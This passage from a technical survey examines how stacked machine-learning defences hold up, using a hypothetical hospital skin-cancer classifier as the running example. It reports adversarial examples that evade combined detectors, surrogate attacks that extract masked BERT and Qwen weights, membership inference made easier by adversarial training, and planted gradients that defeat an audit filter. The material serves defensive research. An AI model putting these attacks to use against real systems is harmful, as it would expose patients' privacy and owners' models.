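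- **An ensemble of specialists** combines a general classifier with others that each handle only some of the classes. Disagreement between them suggests that someone has altered the image.
- **Three detectors** from different research teams examine the same image, and the system rejects it if any of them objects.

The first two combinations used parts that were meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. He and colleagues themselves combined the three detectors.

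They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, so the useful comparison is how much they had to change the images. The table gives the average size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST (digits) | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
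| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | Not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.18 |

The combinations did make the attacker change the images more. On MNIST, the complete feature-squeezing system required changes 23% larger than its strongest part did. He and colleagues call even these changes very small, which seems an understatement. A change of 4.76 spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels would be 0.17 per pixel, enough for a person to notice. Their description is fair for the three detectors, where a change of 0.18 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph is about 0.003 each, less than the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

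In the second row, the combination looks weaker than colour reduction alone, probably because the attack on colour reduction alone was not very efficient. An image that gets past the combined system must produce similar answers with and without colour reduction, so it will usually fool colour reduction alone as well. A better search should therefore have found changes of around 0.6 for colour reduction too.

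He and colleagues also tested whether examples made to fool one detector would fool the other two. Examples made for a detector by Gong and colleagues fooled one by Feinman and colleagues 96% of the time. Examples made for Feinman's detector fooled Gong's only 21% of the time and the third detector only 18% of the time. An attacker who searched for a change that fooled all three at once always found one, even though Feinman's detector and the third might seem fairly diverse on these figures. A low correlation between failures on attacks aimed at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the stack will resist an attack aimed at all its layers.

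*ATHENA* (2020) reports more optimistic results. No set of two or three image transformations seemed effective against every kind of attack, but the transformations in larger and more varied collections could complement each other. This is a reasonable argument for coverage, but establishing redundancy would require attacking the whole collection with full knowledge of it, as He and colleagues did with their three combinations.

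The 2017 experiments used small images and defences that all work on the same input. An attacker with the weights can test a change to an image against every layer before submitting it. The results are strong evidence against stacking several such filters. They are weak evidence about other combinations, such as differential privacy with a query limit, because an attacker cannot defeat both by changing a few pixels.

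### A test with stacked weight masks

A second test of stacking concerns the masks that a trusted execution environment (TEE) uses to hide a model's weights from a phone's graphics processor. Zhou, Li and colleagues examined seven published masking schemes and found that they used only four basic masks. If W is the table of original weights, the most general efficient combination of the four is

(W + S + L)DΠ.

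S is the sparse mask (mostly zeros), L is the low-rank mask (built from two narrow tables), D scales the columns, and Π shuffles them.

Any practical stack of these masks, in any order, reduces to this form. Two shuffles are equivalent to one. Multiplying a column by 2 and then by 5 is the same as multiplying it by 10. The sum of two sparse tables is still fairly sparse, and the sum of two low-rank tables still has fairly low rank. A developer who applied ten such masks would therefore have no more than four kinds of protection.

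The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a model protected by two masks is no easier to extract than one protected by either mask alone. For example, an attacker who sees only shuffled weights might be able to efficiently imitate everything they would see if the weights were also scaled, by multiplying each column by a random number drawn the way the real mask draws it. If so, any attack that works on shuffled and scaled weights would also work on shuffled weights, because the attacker could add the scaling before running the attack.

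The proof requires such an imitation to be possible starting from either mask alone. The imitation must also reproduce the inputs and results that pass through the graphics processor, and cover every change of mask. These conditions could fail if, for example, the second mask depended on the secret weights, or if the device had to reveal extra information to remove it. Even when they hold, the theorem establishes only that an attack is no easier with both masks, so the second mask may add no protection.

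All four masks share the weakness of leaving the directions of the columns largely visible. If a column of 768 weights is treated as an arrow in 768-dimensional space, the masks affect it as follows.

- Shuffling changes the arrow's place in the list but not the arrow.
- Scaling changes its length, or at most reverses it.
- A sparse mask alters few of its 768 coordinates. If it changed 1% of them by about the size of a typical weight, the arrow would turn by only about 6 degrees.
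- A low-rank mask can push the arrow only within a few dimensions. With a rank of 2, it leaves the part of the arrow in the other 766 dimensions unchanged.

An attacker who knows which public model the developer started from can exploit this. Zhou, Li and colleagues tested their attack on one image model and three language models. The table compares the accuracy of surrogates built with different information, averaged over each model's tasks. In every case the attacker also had about 1% of the task's training data.

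| Model | Public model only | Weights with one mask | Weights with all four masks | Unmasked weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base (images) | 68.4% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| BERT-Base | 55.8% | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.9% | 89.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.8% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 93.9% |

Across ten combinations of model and task, the attacker's surrogate averaged 90.6% against a single mask and 90.0% against all four. An attacker who ignored the masked weights and relied on the public model averaged 62.5%. The three extra masks therefore reduced the attacker's 28-point advantage by about 0.6 points. Each result comes from a single run, so this difference may be due to chance.

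The researchers then added two masks that blend columns, one of which also blends rows. In a prototype, the time to run one protected block of BERT-Base rose only from 856 to 903 milliseconds. Surrogate accuracy fell to an average of 62.2%, about the same as for an attacker with only the public model. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's advice because the new masks disturb the property that the old ones leave exposed.

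However, the researchers used their existing attack and did not adapt it to the new masks. They do not claim universal security, and they say that matching the public-model attacker is an experimental result, not a formal limit. Results also varied widely around the average. With ViT-Base, the surrogate did worse than one built from the public model alone. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on SST-2, a test of whether text is positive or negative, it scored 66.9%, compared with 51.2% for the public model alone. A sensible attacker, who would ignore the masked weights whenever they made the surrogate worse, would still improve accuracy by about 6% on average relative to the public model alone.

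The study also assumes that the TEE is secure. An attacker who could read the masks from it would defeat all six at once.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Layers may be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat them all, because the attacker may decide that the effort is not worthwhile. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the effort needed to get around a protection its "work factor" and recommend comparing it with the attacker's resources. A password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. That many might be enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer making a million guesses a second could try them all in less than half a second.

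Suppose a system requires two such passwords. If it reveals whether the first is right before asking for the second, an attacker needs at most 913,952 attempts, twice as many as for one password. If it checks them together and reveals only whether both are right, there are about 209 billion possibilities, which the same computer would take 2.4 days to try. An extra layer can therefore multiply an attacker's work, rather than just add to it, if the attacker has to beat the layers together.

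Defeating several layers together often takes less work than the total needed to defeat each one separately. The attacker in He et al. could fool three detectors with changes only about 60% larger than those needed with no detector. Work on one model may also produce a tool that makes the next model easier to attack, as with automated tools for undoing obfuscation.

The attacker can also choose the cheapest route. Suppose copying the classifier through the interface would cost the rival $5,000, and a new layer would raise this to $15,000. If an engineer would hand over the weights for a bribe of $8,000, the layer has raised the cost of theft by only $3,000, and further layers on the interface would not raise it at all. The hospitals would get more protection from requiring two engineers to approve any copy of the weights. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "separation of privilege", and it means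 that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to release the weights.

Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a work factor can be very hard to estimate. An attacker who cannot break a mechanism by trying every possibility may wait for a hardware failure or search for a programming error, and defenders can hardly know how long that will take. Abadi and colleagues, who apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to private learning, point out that DP makes part of this estimate unnecessary. Its guarantee allows unlimited queries, so developers do not have to estimate how many an attacker can make. Abadi and colleagues found separation of privilege difficult to apply to DP training itself, and suggest that it may belong in a separate, outer layer.

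### Gaining time to respond

Delay can help the hospitals even if the attacker is willing to pay for it. Suppose that the rival needs 100,000 answers and gets 1,000 an hour, so the attack takes 100 hours. If monitoring has a 2% chance of detecting the attack in any hour, independently of the other hours, the rival escapes notice with probability

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13.

A second layer that doubles the time needed would reduce this to 0.018.

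These figures depend on the same questionable assumption as the redundancy calculation. A monitor that doesn't detect a pattern in the first hour will probably miss it in the fiftieth. If half of rivals use queries that look just like a clinic's, at least half will escape detection however long they take.

Delay also helps only if someone is monitoring for attacks. An attacker who has copied the model file can work on it offline for months without triggering any alarm. The defender must also be able to limit the harm after detecting an attack. If the hospitals notice the rival after 20,000 answers, they can close the account and perhaps stop it from building a good surrogate, but they cannot undo the loss of privacy if they notice the insurer an hour after it has identified a patient.

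Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss "compromise recording", in which a mechanism reliably reveals a breach instead of preventing it. For example, a thief has to damage a flimsy cabinet to get past its unbreakable padlock. Knowing about a breach helps an army replace a leaked plan, but it doesn't let patients replace their medical histories. Saltzer and Schroeder add that computer systems seldom use this approach because a clever intruder can erase the traces. DP has no such record either, and Abadi and colleagues note that nobody had proposed a way to detect the rare failures that δ permits.

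With the four older weight masks, changing secrets more often may make extraction easier. Zhou, Li and colleagues found that a device owner who records several differently masked versions of the same weights can compare them. Regular changes may therefore be a poor way to make use of a delay with these masks, even though they give an attacker less time to work on each secret.

### A guarantee that survives other failures

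Redundancy depends on how the layers' failures are related, which defenders can rarely measure. A proven guarantee can avoid this problem. With differential privacy at ε = 1, the insurer's limit of 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 1% still holds after the weights leak, regardless of why the other layers failed.

This makes it safer to multiply probabilities. Suppose that access control keeps out 90% of insurers and that each patient contributed one photograph. An insurer who gets in can identify at most 2.7% of the patients it looks for, so the chance that a given insurer gets in and identifies a given patient is at most about 0.27%. Ordinary layers might fail together, which would make this multiplication wrong, but here the 2.7% limit applies to an insurer who has already got in.

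DP provides no such floor against theft of the classifier or adversarial examples. At ε = 8, its floor against membership inference is so weak that the hospitals would again be relying almost entirely on the layers in front. The other layers must also not reuse the training records. There is good reason to store the photographs and the weights on separate servers, because an intruder who copies both from the same server has bypassed both access control and DP.

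A proof also cannot rule out errors in the software that implements DP. Abadi and colleagues caution that DP is not a cure-all and that its complex techniques may create opportunities for new flaws. The hospitals would need to check the code and audit the model before relying on the limit.

### Complexity and false confidence

Each layer can also have flaws of its own. Saltzer and Schroeder's first principle, "economy of mechanism", is to keep a protection system as small and simple as possible. They explain that ordinary use does not reveal security errors, because ordinary users do not try to get in where they should not. Finding these errors requires close inspection, which becomes harder as the system grows.

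A rough calculation shows when this objection should prevail. Suppose that a second layer reduces the insurer's chance of success on a route from 0.1 to 0.055, but has a probability b of containing an error that opens a new route. If the insurer would find any such error, its overall chance is

1 − (1 − 0.055)(1 − b).

This is below the original 0.1 only if b is less than 4.8%. If the two layers failed independently, the hospitals could tolerate a b of up to 9.1%. Correlation therefore makes a layer less useful and leaves less room for mistakes in building it. Extra filters also inconvenience honest users, because two filters that each wrongly reject 2% of clinics' photographs could together wrongly reject up to 4%.

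The hospitals can avoid some of this risk by choosing layers that simplify the system. Removing an unnecessary feature from the interface, or deleting photographs they no longer need, protects them without adding complexity. DP does not simplify the system, and Abadi and colleagues conclude that neither DP-SGD nor PATE, the method in which many teacher models vote, does well on economy of mechanism. PATE has more parts than DP-SGD, but they are separate from the teachers' training, and people can understand its basic idea without advanced mathematics. If a hundred models trained on different patients agree on a diagnosis, it probably does not depend on any one patient. Abadi and colleagues consider it an advantage that PATE is easy to understand, because Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to make fewer mistakes with protections they understood.

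The other common objection is that a long list of defences makes people feel safer than they are. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that seem logically impossible to defeat, "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole". The hospitals might, for example, accept a guarantee as weak as ε = 8 because the interface has a query limit, and a loose query limit because the classifier has DP. If someone then stole the model file, the patients would have almost no guarantee.

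This is a good reason to distrust a count of layers, but not to remove layers that work. Someone with a single strong defence can be overconfident too. The hospitals can guard against overconfidence by writing down which route each layer protects and what would remain if that layer failed, and by having testers who know the system's full design attack all of it. If the testers get through almost as easily with a layer as without it, the hospitals should not count that layer as protection.

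## When combined defences weaken or support each other

A layer that adds no protection wastes effort but may leave the other layers as strong as before. Other layers weaken the defences they are combined with. Two defences can each work when tested separately, but one can stop working when the classifier has both. This differs from correlated failure, in which the same attacks get past two defences that do not affect each other.

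### Alignment and conflict

Suppose a developer applies defence A against one risk and then defence B against another. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, say that the defences align if neither affects the risk that the other protects against, if A makes B more effective, or if A already does what B is meant to do. They conflict if B makes A ineffective.

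- **B removes a weakness that A relies on.** Some owners train a model to give odd answers to a few secret images so that they can recognise a stolen copy. This exploits the model's tendency to memorise unusual examples, which DP-SGD suppresses.
- **B overwrites A's changes.** If the hospitals train the classifier to resist adversarial examples and then retrain it to be equally accurate for all skin tones, the later training may erase the effect of the earlier training.

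One published rule for avoiding conflicts allows at most one defence at each stage of the pipeline. A defence before training alters the data, one during training alters the procedure, and one after training alters the finished model, its inputs or its outputs. The rule fails because each stage affects the next. For example, the owner adds the secret images before training, but using DP-SGD during training can still prevent the model from learning them.

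The rule also forbids pairs that work. For example, the hospitals could mark a few of the classifier's answers by altering them, and also show doctors which parts of a photograph most influenced each diagnosis. The rule forbids this pair because both steps happen after training, but the explanations don't change the model, so they don't interfere with the marking.

### Predicting conflicts with Def\Con

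With Duddu and colleagues' own method, Def\Con, a developer checks for the causes of conflict directly.

1. If both defences act at the same stage, they conflict if the later one changes the whole model or every training record. Otherwise they are compatible.
2. If they act at different stages, the developer checks whether the earlier one relies on a weakness in the model. If it does not, they are compatible.
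3. If it does, they conflict if the later defence reduces that weakness, even as a side effect.

For three or more defences, the developer repeats the check for each pair and tries different orders within a stage.

Duddu and colleagues first compared the method's predictions with published results for eight pairs of defences. They then tested 30 new pairs on two image classifiers, one that sorts pictures of clothing into ten types (Fashion-MNIST) and one that predicts whether a face belongs to someone under 30 (UTKFace). They counted a pair as conflicting if either defence did worse in the pair than alone on either dataset.

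The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs.

| Pairs | Def\Con | One defence per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Eight known pairs | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new pairs, standard settings | 81% | 36% |
| 30 new pairs, after tuning the settings | 86% | 36% |

These comparisons favour Def\Con. The stage rule scores lower than the 50% that would come from calling every pair compatible, and it did not correctly identify any conflicts. Duddu and colleagues also used earlier results to refine Def\Con, so its 90% score does not come from an independent test. The 36% in the last row is the score from before tuning, but the updated score would be only 37%.

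On the new pairs, Def\Con identified all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicts. Missing a conflict is the more dangerous mistake, because the developer then relies on a defence that no longer works. One of the three missed conflicts disappeared when the researchers changed the defences' settings, but the other two remained.

One of those two involved adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. The researchers followed it with pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights to remove hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. Accuracy on adversarial images fell from 77% to 46% for clothing and from 37% to zero for faces. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the deleted weights had also helped the model resist adversarial examples, in which case pruning overwrote the earlier defence. Def\Con did not detect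 the conflict because it checks for overwriting only when both defences act at the same stage.

The evidence for Def\Con comes almost entirely from image classifiers. The researchers also tried a table of census data, but only four of their eleven defences worked with it, which left two pairs to test. Both pairs behaved as Def\Con predicted. The researchers think the method should extend to other kinds of data and models, but they did not test language models. Def\Con also does not predict how much a combination will reduce accuracy.

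### Ownership watermarks and DP-SGD

An ownership watermark is an unusual behaviour deliberately built into a model to help its owner recognise copies. The hospitals might add 100 pictures of traffic signs to the training data and give each a random diagnosis. If a rival's model gives the same diagnoses for the same signs, the rival probably copied the classifier.

A model can learn random labels only by memorising each image, which DP-SGD makes difficult. Szyller and Asokan tested the combination with 100 secret images, ten classes and ε = 3. The first three columns of results show how many secret labels the models reproduced.

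| Dataset | Watermark alone | With DP-SGD | With DP-SGD for the other images only | Chance that an unrelated model matches the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 36% | 97% | About 3 in a trillion |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 30% | 99% | About 2 in 100 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% | 67% | About 30% |

Szyller and Asokan consider the watermark destroyed in all three cases, because they count any fall of more than 30 percentage points as a conflict. The last column suggests that this is too strict for two of them. If an unrelated model has a one in ten chance of giving each secret label, the probability that it gives at least c of the 100 is

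Σ C(100, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = c to 100.

An owner whose model still reproduces 36 labels therefore has strong evidence against someone with an exact copy. The evidence could be weaker against someone with a surrogate, which might not learn those labels. If the owner's model reproduces only 12 labels, the owner has no useful evidence.

Radioactive data, a different kind of watermark, survived DP-SGD. It slightly alters some of the training images (10% in this study) so that they all push the model in a few chosen directions. A model trained on them has a lower error on the altered images than on the originals. DP-SGD reduced this difference on all three datasets but left it large enough to detect, probably because many altered images teach the model the same thing. A differentially private model can learn a phone number that appears in hundreds of emails in much the same way.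 Def\Con wrongly predicted a conflict between the two defences, its only error on the eight known pairs.

Szyller and Asokan also tried applying ordinary training to the secret images and DP-SGD to everything else. This restored the watermark on the two simpler datasets and much of it on CIFAR-10. They question whether the model is still differentially private. It should be for the patients, as long as the traffic signs and their labels do not depend on the patients' records, because an update that uses only the current weights and the traffic signs is post-processing. The guarantee would not cover the traffic signs, which do not need it because they are public.

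Duddu and colleagues later found that a watermark in the service's predictions avoids the conflict. The service deliberately changes 0.2% of its predictions, and a surrogate trained on its output learns the changes. With DP-SGD at ε = 1.36, the clothing surrogates reproduced every changed prediction. The face surrogates, at ε = 2.89, reproduced 79%, compared with 78% without DP-SGD.

This watermark would be a poor choice for the hospitals because one clinic photograph in 500 would get a deliberately wrong diagnosis. A stolen weight file would also not carry the watermark.

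Dataset inference is another way to recognise a copy, and it requires no change to the model. It tests whether a suspect model responds differently to the owner's training data than to new data. Szyller and Asokan found that it worked equally well with and without DP-SGD, so the two count as compatible. But the owner has to send some of the training records to the suspect model. If a rival runs that model on its own server, the hospitals would be sending the rival their patients' photographs. The test can also wrongly flag a model that someone else, such as another group of hospitals, trained independently on similar data.

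### Adversarial training and DP-SGD

At each step of adversarial training, the developer alters the training photographs to mislead the current model, then trains it on the altered versions. Def\Con predicts that adversarial training conflicts with DP-SGD, because both change the whole model during training. Duddu and colleagues left out all ten pairs in which both defences act during training, so they did not test this prediction.

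If the hospitals applied ordinary adversarial training and DP-SGD one after the other to the same photographs, the privacy proof would no longer cover the finished classifier. If adversarial training came first, the weights would already contain information about patients that DP-SGD could not remove. If it came second, it would train the classifier on the private photographs again without noise.

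DP-SGD can train on altered versions of patients' photographs without increasing ε. Each altered version depends only on the original photograph, its label and the current weights, so at each step DP-SGD can compute the gradient from the altered version, clip it to length R and add the usual noise. Each patient can still change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most R.

The hospitals would lose this protection if they used two altered versions of each photograph and clipped each version's gradient separately. One patient could then change the sum by 2R, but the noise would only be large enough for a change of R. Wu and colleagues, whom Duddu and colleagues cite, avoid this problem in a related method by averaging the gradients from several versions of an example before clipping.

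The remaining conflict concerns accuracy. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hayes, Balle and Kumar, which found that models trained for both goals generalised worse to new data. They also cite later attempts to reduce this loss of accuracy, including starting from a model trained on public data.

Szyller and Asokan's results for each method alone suggest how large the loss could be. Their CIFAR-10 network was 92% accurate without defences, 88% with adversarial training and 38% with DP-SGD at ε = 3. They assume that a pair of defences is at most as accurate as the worse of the two alone, so combining these two would give at most 38% accuracy. Accuracy on adversarial images could be no higher, because a model that withstands every small change to a photograph must also classify the unchanged photograph correctly. By comparison, the network with adversarial training alone classified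 82% of adversarial images correctly.

This network's accuracy under private training was unusually low, since other CIFAR-10 models exceed 80% at ε ≈ 8. On the easier clothing images, Duddu and colleagues measured 87% accuracy with either method alone, so the same argument rules out very little. The hospitals would have to train a model with both methods on their own photographs to find out how much accuracy they would lose.

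### Adversarial training and membership inference

Adversarial training can also help the insurer. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) studied six defences against adversarial examples, three of them with proofs of robustness, and found that all six made membership inference easier.

They measured the attacker's advantage over guessing:

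advantage = 2 × (share of correct guesses − 1/2).

An attack's advantage is 1 if it is always right and 0 if it guesses randomly. Compared with undefended models, the advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on Yale Face, a set of face photographs, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and twice on Fashion-MNIST. If an attack on the hospitals' ordinary classifier were right 55% of the time, an advantage 4.5 times as large would make it right 72.5% of the time.

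The increase occurs because robust training is designed to keep the model's answer the same under every small change to a photograph, but can do this only for photographs in the training set. Each training photograph therefore influences a whole region around it. One robust CIFAR-10 model that Song and colleagues examined was 99% accurate on its training data and 87% accurate on new data, compared with 100% and 95% for the corresponding ordinary model. The gap attack, which guesses that a photograph was in the training set whenever the model labels it correctly, would be right 56% of the time for the robust model and 52.5% for the ordinary one. The difference in accuracy gaps alone therefore makes the attack's advantage over random guessing 2.4 times as large for the robust model.

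Song and colleagues improved on the usual confidence attack by also testing altered photographs. An insurer could make an adversarial version of an applicant's photograph and run the classifier on it. If the classifier remains confident in the right answer, the original was probably in its training data.

Def\Con would not warn the hospitals that their patients have less privacy, because adversarial training still works and so the combination does not count as a conflict. Duddu and colleagues considered rejecting any pair in which one defence increases the risk that the other reduces, but decided against it because this would also reject many pairs that work well together.

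DP-SGD with a small ε would still limit the improved attack, provided that the hospitals combined it with adversarial training correctly.

### A filter that preserves the proof

Some defences do support DP-SGD. One is a filter by Modi and colleagues that removes training examples the model is likely to memorise. In the main experiments, they scored each example by the largest entry in its gradient. After each pass through the data, they dropped the five highest-scoring examples in each class for the rest of training. Over 100 passes, this removed 10% of CIFAR-10's training images and 8.3% of MNIST's.

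Modi and colleagues prove that using private data to choose records does not add to ε, because each score depends only on the example itself and the current private model.

Suppose the hospitals train on either D′, which contains four patients with scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, or D, which also includes a patient with a score of 8. Dropping the two highest scores leaves 5 and 3 in D′ and 7, 5 and 3 in D. The datasets still differ by exactly one record, as they would for any scores, but that record now belongs to the patient who scored 7.

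The privacy proof compares the two training runs one step at a time, assuming they have produced the same model so far. Each step of DP-SGD limits the effect of any one record, so it does not matter that the record has changed. The privacy losses from the steps add up to the same ε as without the filter.

This argument could fail if the filter compared each gradient with the average, because the extra patient would shift the average and could change whether the filter dropped many other patients. The proof also requires that the order of the records does not matter, so it does not cover DP-FTRL, another private training method. It would not cover a list of the dropped patients either, so the hospitals would have to keep that list secret.

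Modi and colleagues then audited models with a proven ε of 10 by planting several kinds of input.

| Planted input | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial example | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image along the direction of least variation | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

The filter greatly reduced the measured ε in all six tests, and accuracy on new data fell by less than one percentage point. A measured ε of 0 means only that the audit could not detect the image. In a wider set of tests with simpler inputs, the measured ε rose in three cases. Modi and colleagues suggest this was chance, because they trained only 400 models for each audit. Accuracy also fell from 87.7% to 83.1% in one test on customers' purchase records.

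The filter normally removed the original image after about six passes. The best images redesigned to escape the filter lasted an average of 17 passes out of 100. The longest-lasting one was harder to detect than the original even without the filter, so the redesign made it less useful for the audit.

The filter also helped without DP. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the label-only attack identified 28.5% of the canaries in a HAMP model without the filter and 0.95% with it. The lower figure is still more than nine times the 0.1% expected from guessing.

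The results were much worse when the attacker could insert gradients and use the history of a similar training run. In one attack, Modi and colleagues inserted 500 identical gradients that were just too small for the filter to remove. The measured ε was 27.26 with or without the filter. This does not contradict the proven ε of 10, because the measured value is for the whole group of 500 and the proof covers one record.

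In another attack, the filter made the leak larger. The researchers inserted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 gradients of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. The sizes in each group add up to 500, so the two groups largely cancel out. Without the filter, the measured ε for the group was 4.43. The filter removed the 500 larger gradients, which exposed the other 600 and raised the measured ε to 27.26. An unchanged proof guarantees only that the worst case for one record is no worse, so the actual leak can still increase within that limit.

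Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this attack with real inputs, because they could not control the size of the gradients throughout training. The attack also requires the attacker to know the filter's settings. It would matter to the hospitals mainly if each computed its own gradients and one were dishonest.

The filter might also remove the records of patients whose photographs are unusual for medical reasons. Modi and colleagues found that filtering had little effect on minority groups if the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records. The hospitals have few photographs of melanoma on dark skin, so they should measure accuracy for those patients separately before using the filter.

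### Checking a pair of defences

A designer can look for likely conflicts by asking four questions about any pair of defences. The questions draw on Def\Con but also cover the problems it misses.

1. Does either defence rely on a weakness that the other reduces? The filter would probably remove a watermark's secret images, because it looks for exactly the kind of example that a model has to memorise.
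2. Does the later defence change anything that the earlier one needs to stay the same? The designer should ask this even if they act at different stages, as adversarial training and pruning do.
3. Does either defence make a different attack easier? Adversarial training does this for membership inference.
4. If one defence has a proof, does the other break any of its conditions? For DP, the designer should list every step that reads the private records.

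Rounding the scores of a classifier trained with DP-SGD cannot weaken the differential privacy guarantee, because rounding uses only the scores. It also does not depend on the model having memorised anything.

A designer cannot tell from these questions how serious a conflict will be. With the same watermark and the same ε, strong evidence of ownership remained on MNIST but none remained on CIFAR-10. A designer may also identify a conflict but be wrong about which defence it will weaken. Duddu and colleagues predicted that adversarial training would suppress a watermark made from secret images. In Szyller and Asokan's CIFAR-10 tests, the watermark stayed at 97%, but accuracy on adversarial images fell from 82% to 65%.

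Some conflicts are hard to foresee. Duddu and colleagues found that dataset inference stopped working on a face classifier trained to treat men and women equally. They tried 36 combinations of settings, but none fixed the problem. They suspect that the fairness training moved the decision boundary, which dataset inference relies on.

The hospitals therefore need to test each defence alone and in combination, using their own photographs and attacks designed for the combination. They should repeat the training several times because results vary between runs. Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models to study six pairs, and eleven defences would make 55 pairs. The questions are most useful for ruling out bad combinations before anyone trains that many models to test them.

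## Four layered designs, tested one breach at a time

A system can still depend on just one of its defences even if they do not interfere with each other. A designer can check for this by supposing that the layers fail one at a time and working out what an attacker could do in each case. The results differ between a classifier on the hospitals' server, a classifier on doctors' phones, a model trained on data from many phones or institutions, and a model whose weights anyone can download.

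### A hospital classifier behind an interface

Suppose the hospitals keep their classifier on a server and expect two attackers. The insurer wants to know whether an applicant was a patient, and the rival wants a classifier that works about as well as the hospitals'. Both know how the system works, and either might get an account or buy a stolen copy of the weights. The hospitals use three layers.

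- They train the classifier with DP-SGD, the standard method for differential privacy (DP), at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each patient.
- Clinics have to log in, and each account can send 1,000 photographs an hour.
- The interface returns only "melanoma" or "harmless".

The table shows what each attacker could do if one protection failed and the others held. It includes theft of the weights and of the photographs, which the hospitals' ordinary computer security has to prevent. The percentages assume a false-positive rate of 1%.

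| What fails | What the insurer can do | What the rival can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Identify at most 2.7% of patients | Train a surrogate on 1,000 labels an hour per account |
| The interface returns scores | Identify at most 2.7% of patients | Train a surrogate on more informative answers |
| Logins and query limits | Identify at most 2.7% of patients | Collect labels as fast as the server produces them |
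| DP-SGD, because of a coding error | Test nine applicants a day per account, with no proven limit on accuracy | The same as if nothing had failed |
| Secrecy of the weights | Identify at most 2.7% of patients | Use an exact copy |
| Secrecy of the training photographs | Look the applicant up | Train a classifier on the photographs |

The layers mostly cover different threats and do not back each other up. The exception is the coding error, after which the query limit would still slow the insurer down. The figure of nine applicants a day assumes that the insurer uses the label-only attack that takes 2,500 queries per person.

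If someone steals the weights, differential privacy is the only defence left. It limits what can be learned about each patient's record but doesn't protect the model's function. A rival could run the classifier, sell it or train it further, and a fraudster could use its gradients to find adversarial examples.

The table also suggests that the hospitals could drop the layer that hides scores. At ε = 1, the limit on the insurer is the same with or without scores, so hiding them mainly slows the rival. It also stops doctors from telling a melanoma probability of 51% from one of 99%. The hospitals might reasonably decide that showing the scores helps the clinics more than delaying the rival helps the hospitals.

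### How European regulators weigh the layers

Data protection authorities face a similar question about how much each layer should count. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a strong reason to claim that a trained model is anonymous. In 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, when such a claim is justified.

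According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities should judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. the probability that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and
2. the probability that someone could obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by querying the model.

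Both must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including by people who were never supposed to have the model.

For the hospitals, these are roughly the risks from someone who steals the weights and from someone who uses the interface. Hiding the scores affects only the second risk. The EDPB makes the same point about measures applied to a model's outputs, and says that an evaluation should also consider direct access to the model. The hospitals could not defend a claim of anonymity by describing only their interface.

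Access control still counts, because the EDPB says authorities may expect less resistance to attack from a model that only employees can reach than from a public one, which an unknown number of people could attack in unknown ways. The time and money an attacker would need also matter. The board lists several kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive by itself. Under the choice of training methods, it gives DP as an example of an effective privacy technique. The list also includes tests against known attacks, but the board warns that passing one is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

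This approach favours DP, because DP is the only one of the hospitals' layers that reduces both probabilities. DP also fits the requirement to protect every person, since its limit applies to each record. However, the EDPB does not say what value of ε is small enough or what counts as "insignificant". The hospitals could argue that the remaining risk is insignificant at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 they would have to rely on their tests and on access control.

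They would also have to document their case, including the threat model, the model's theoretical resistance to attack, and who tested it and how. If an authority cannot confirm the claim from these documents, it may conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. Even a successful claim would cover only the classifier, so the training photographs and the clinics' photographs would still be personal data. The opinion does not analyse the stricter rules for sensitive categories such as health data.

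### Separate keys for a classifier on phones

Now suppose the hospitals put the classifier on doctors' phones. They want licensed doctors to be able to use it offline and the file to be useless to everyone else. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for this, called KeyObf, in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*.

KeyObf builds on DynaMO's coupled layers, in which one layer's weights are multiplied by a hidden number α and a later step multiplies by 1/α to restore the right result. With DynaMO, the app contains everything needed to do this, so anyone who has the app can run the model. KeyObf leaves part of the recovery factor out of the app:

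1/α = r_stored · r_key.

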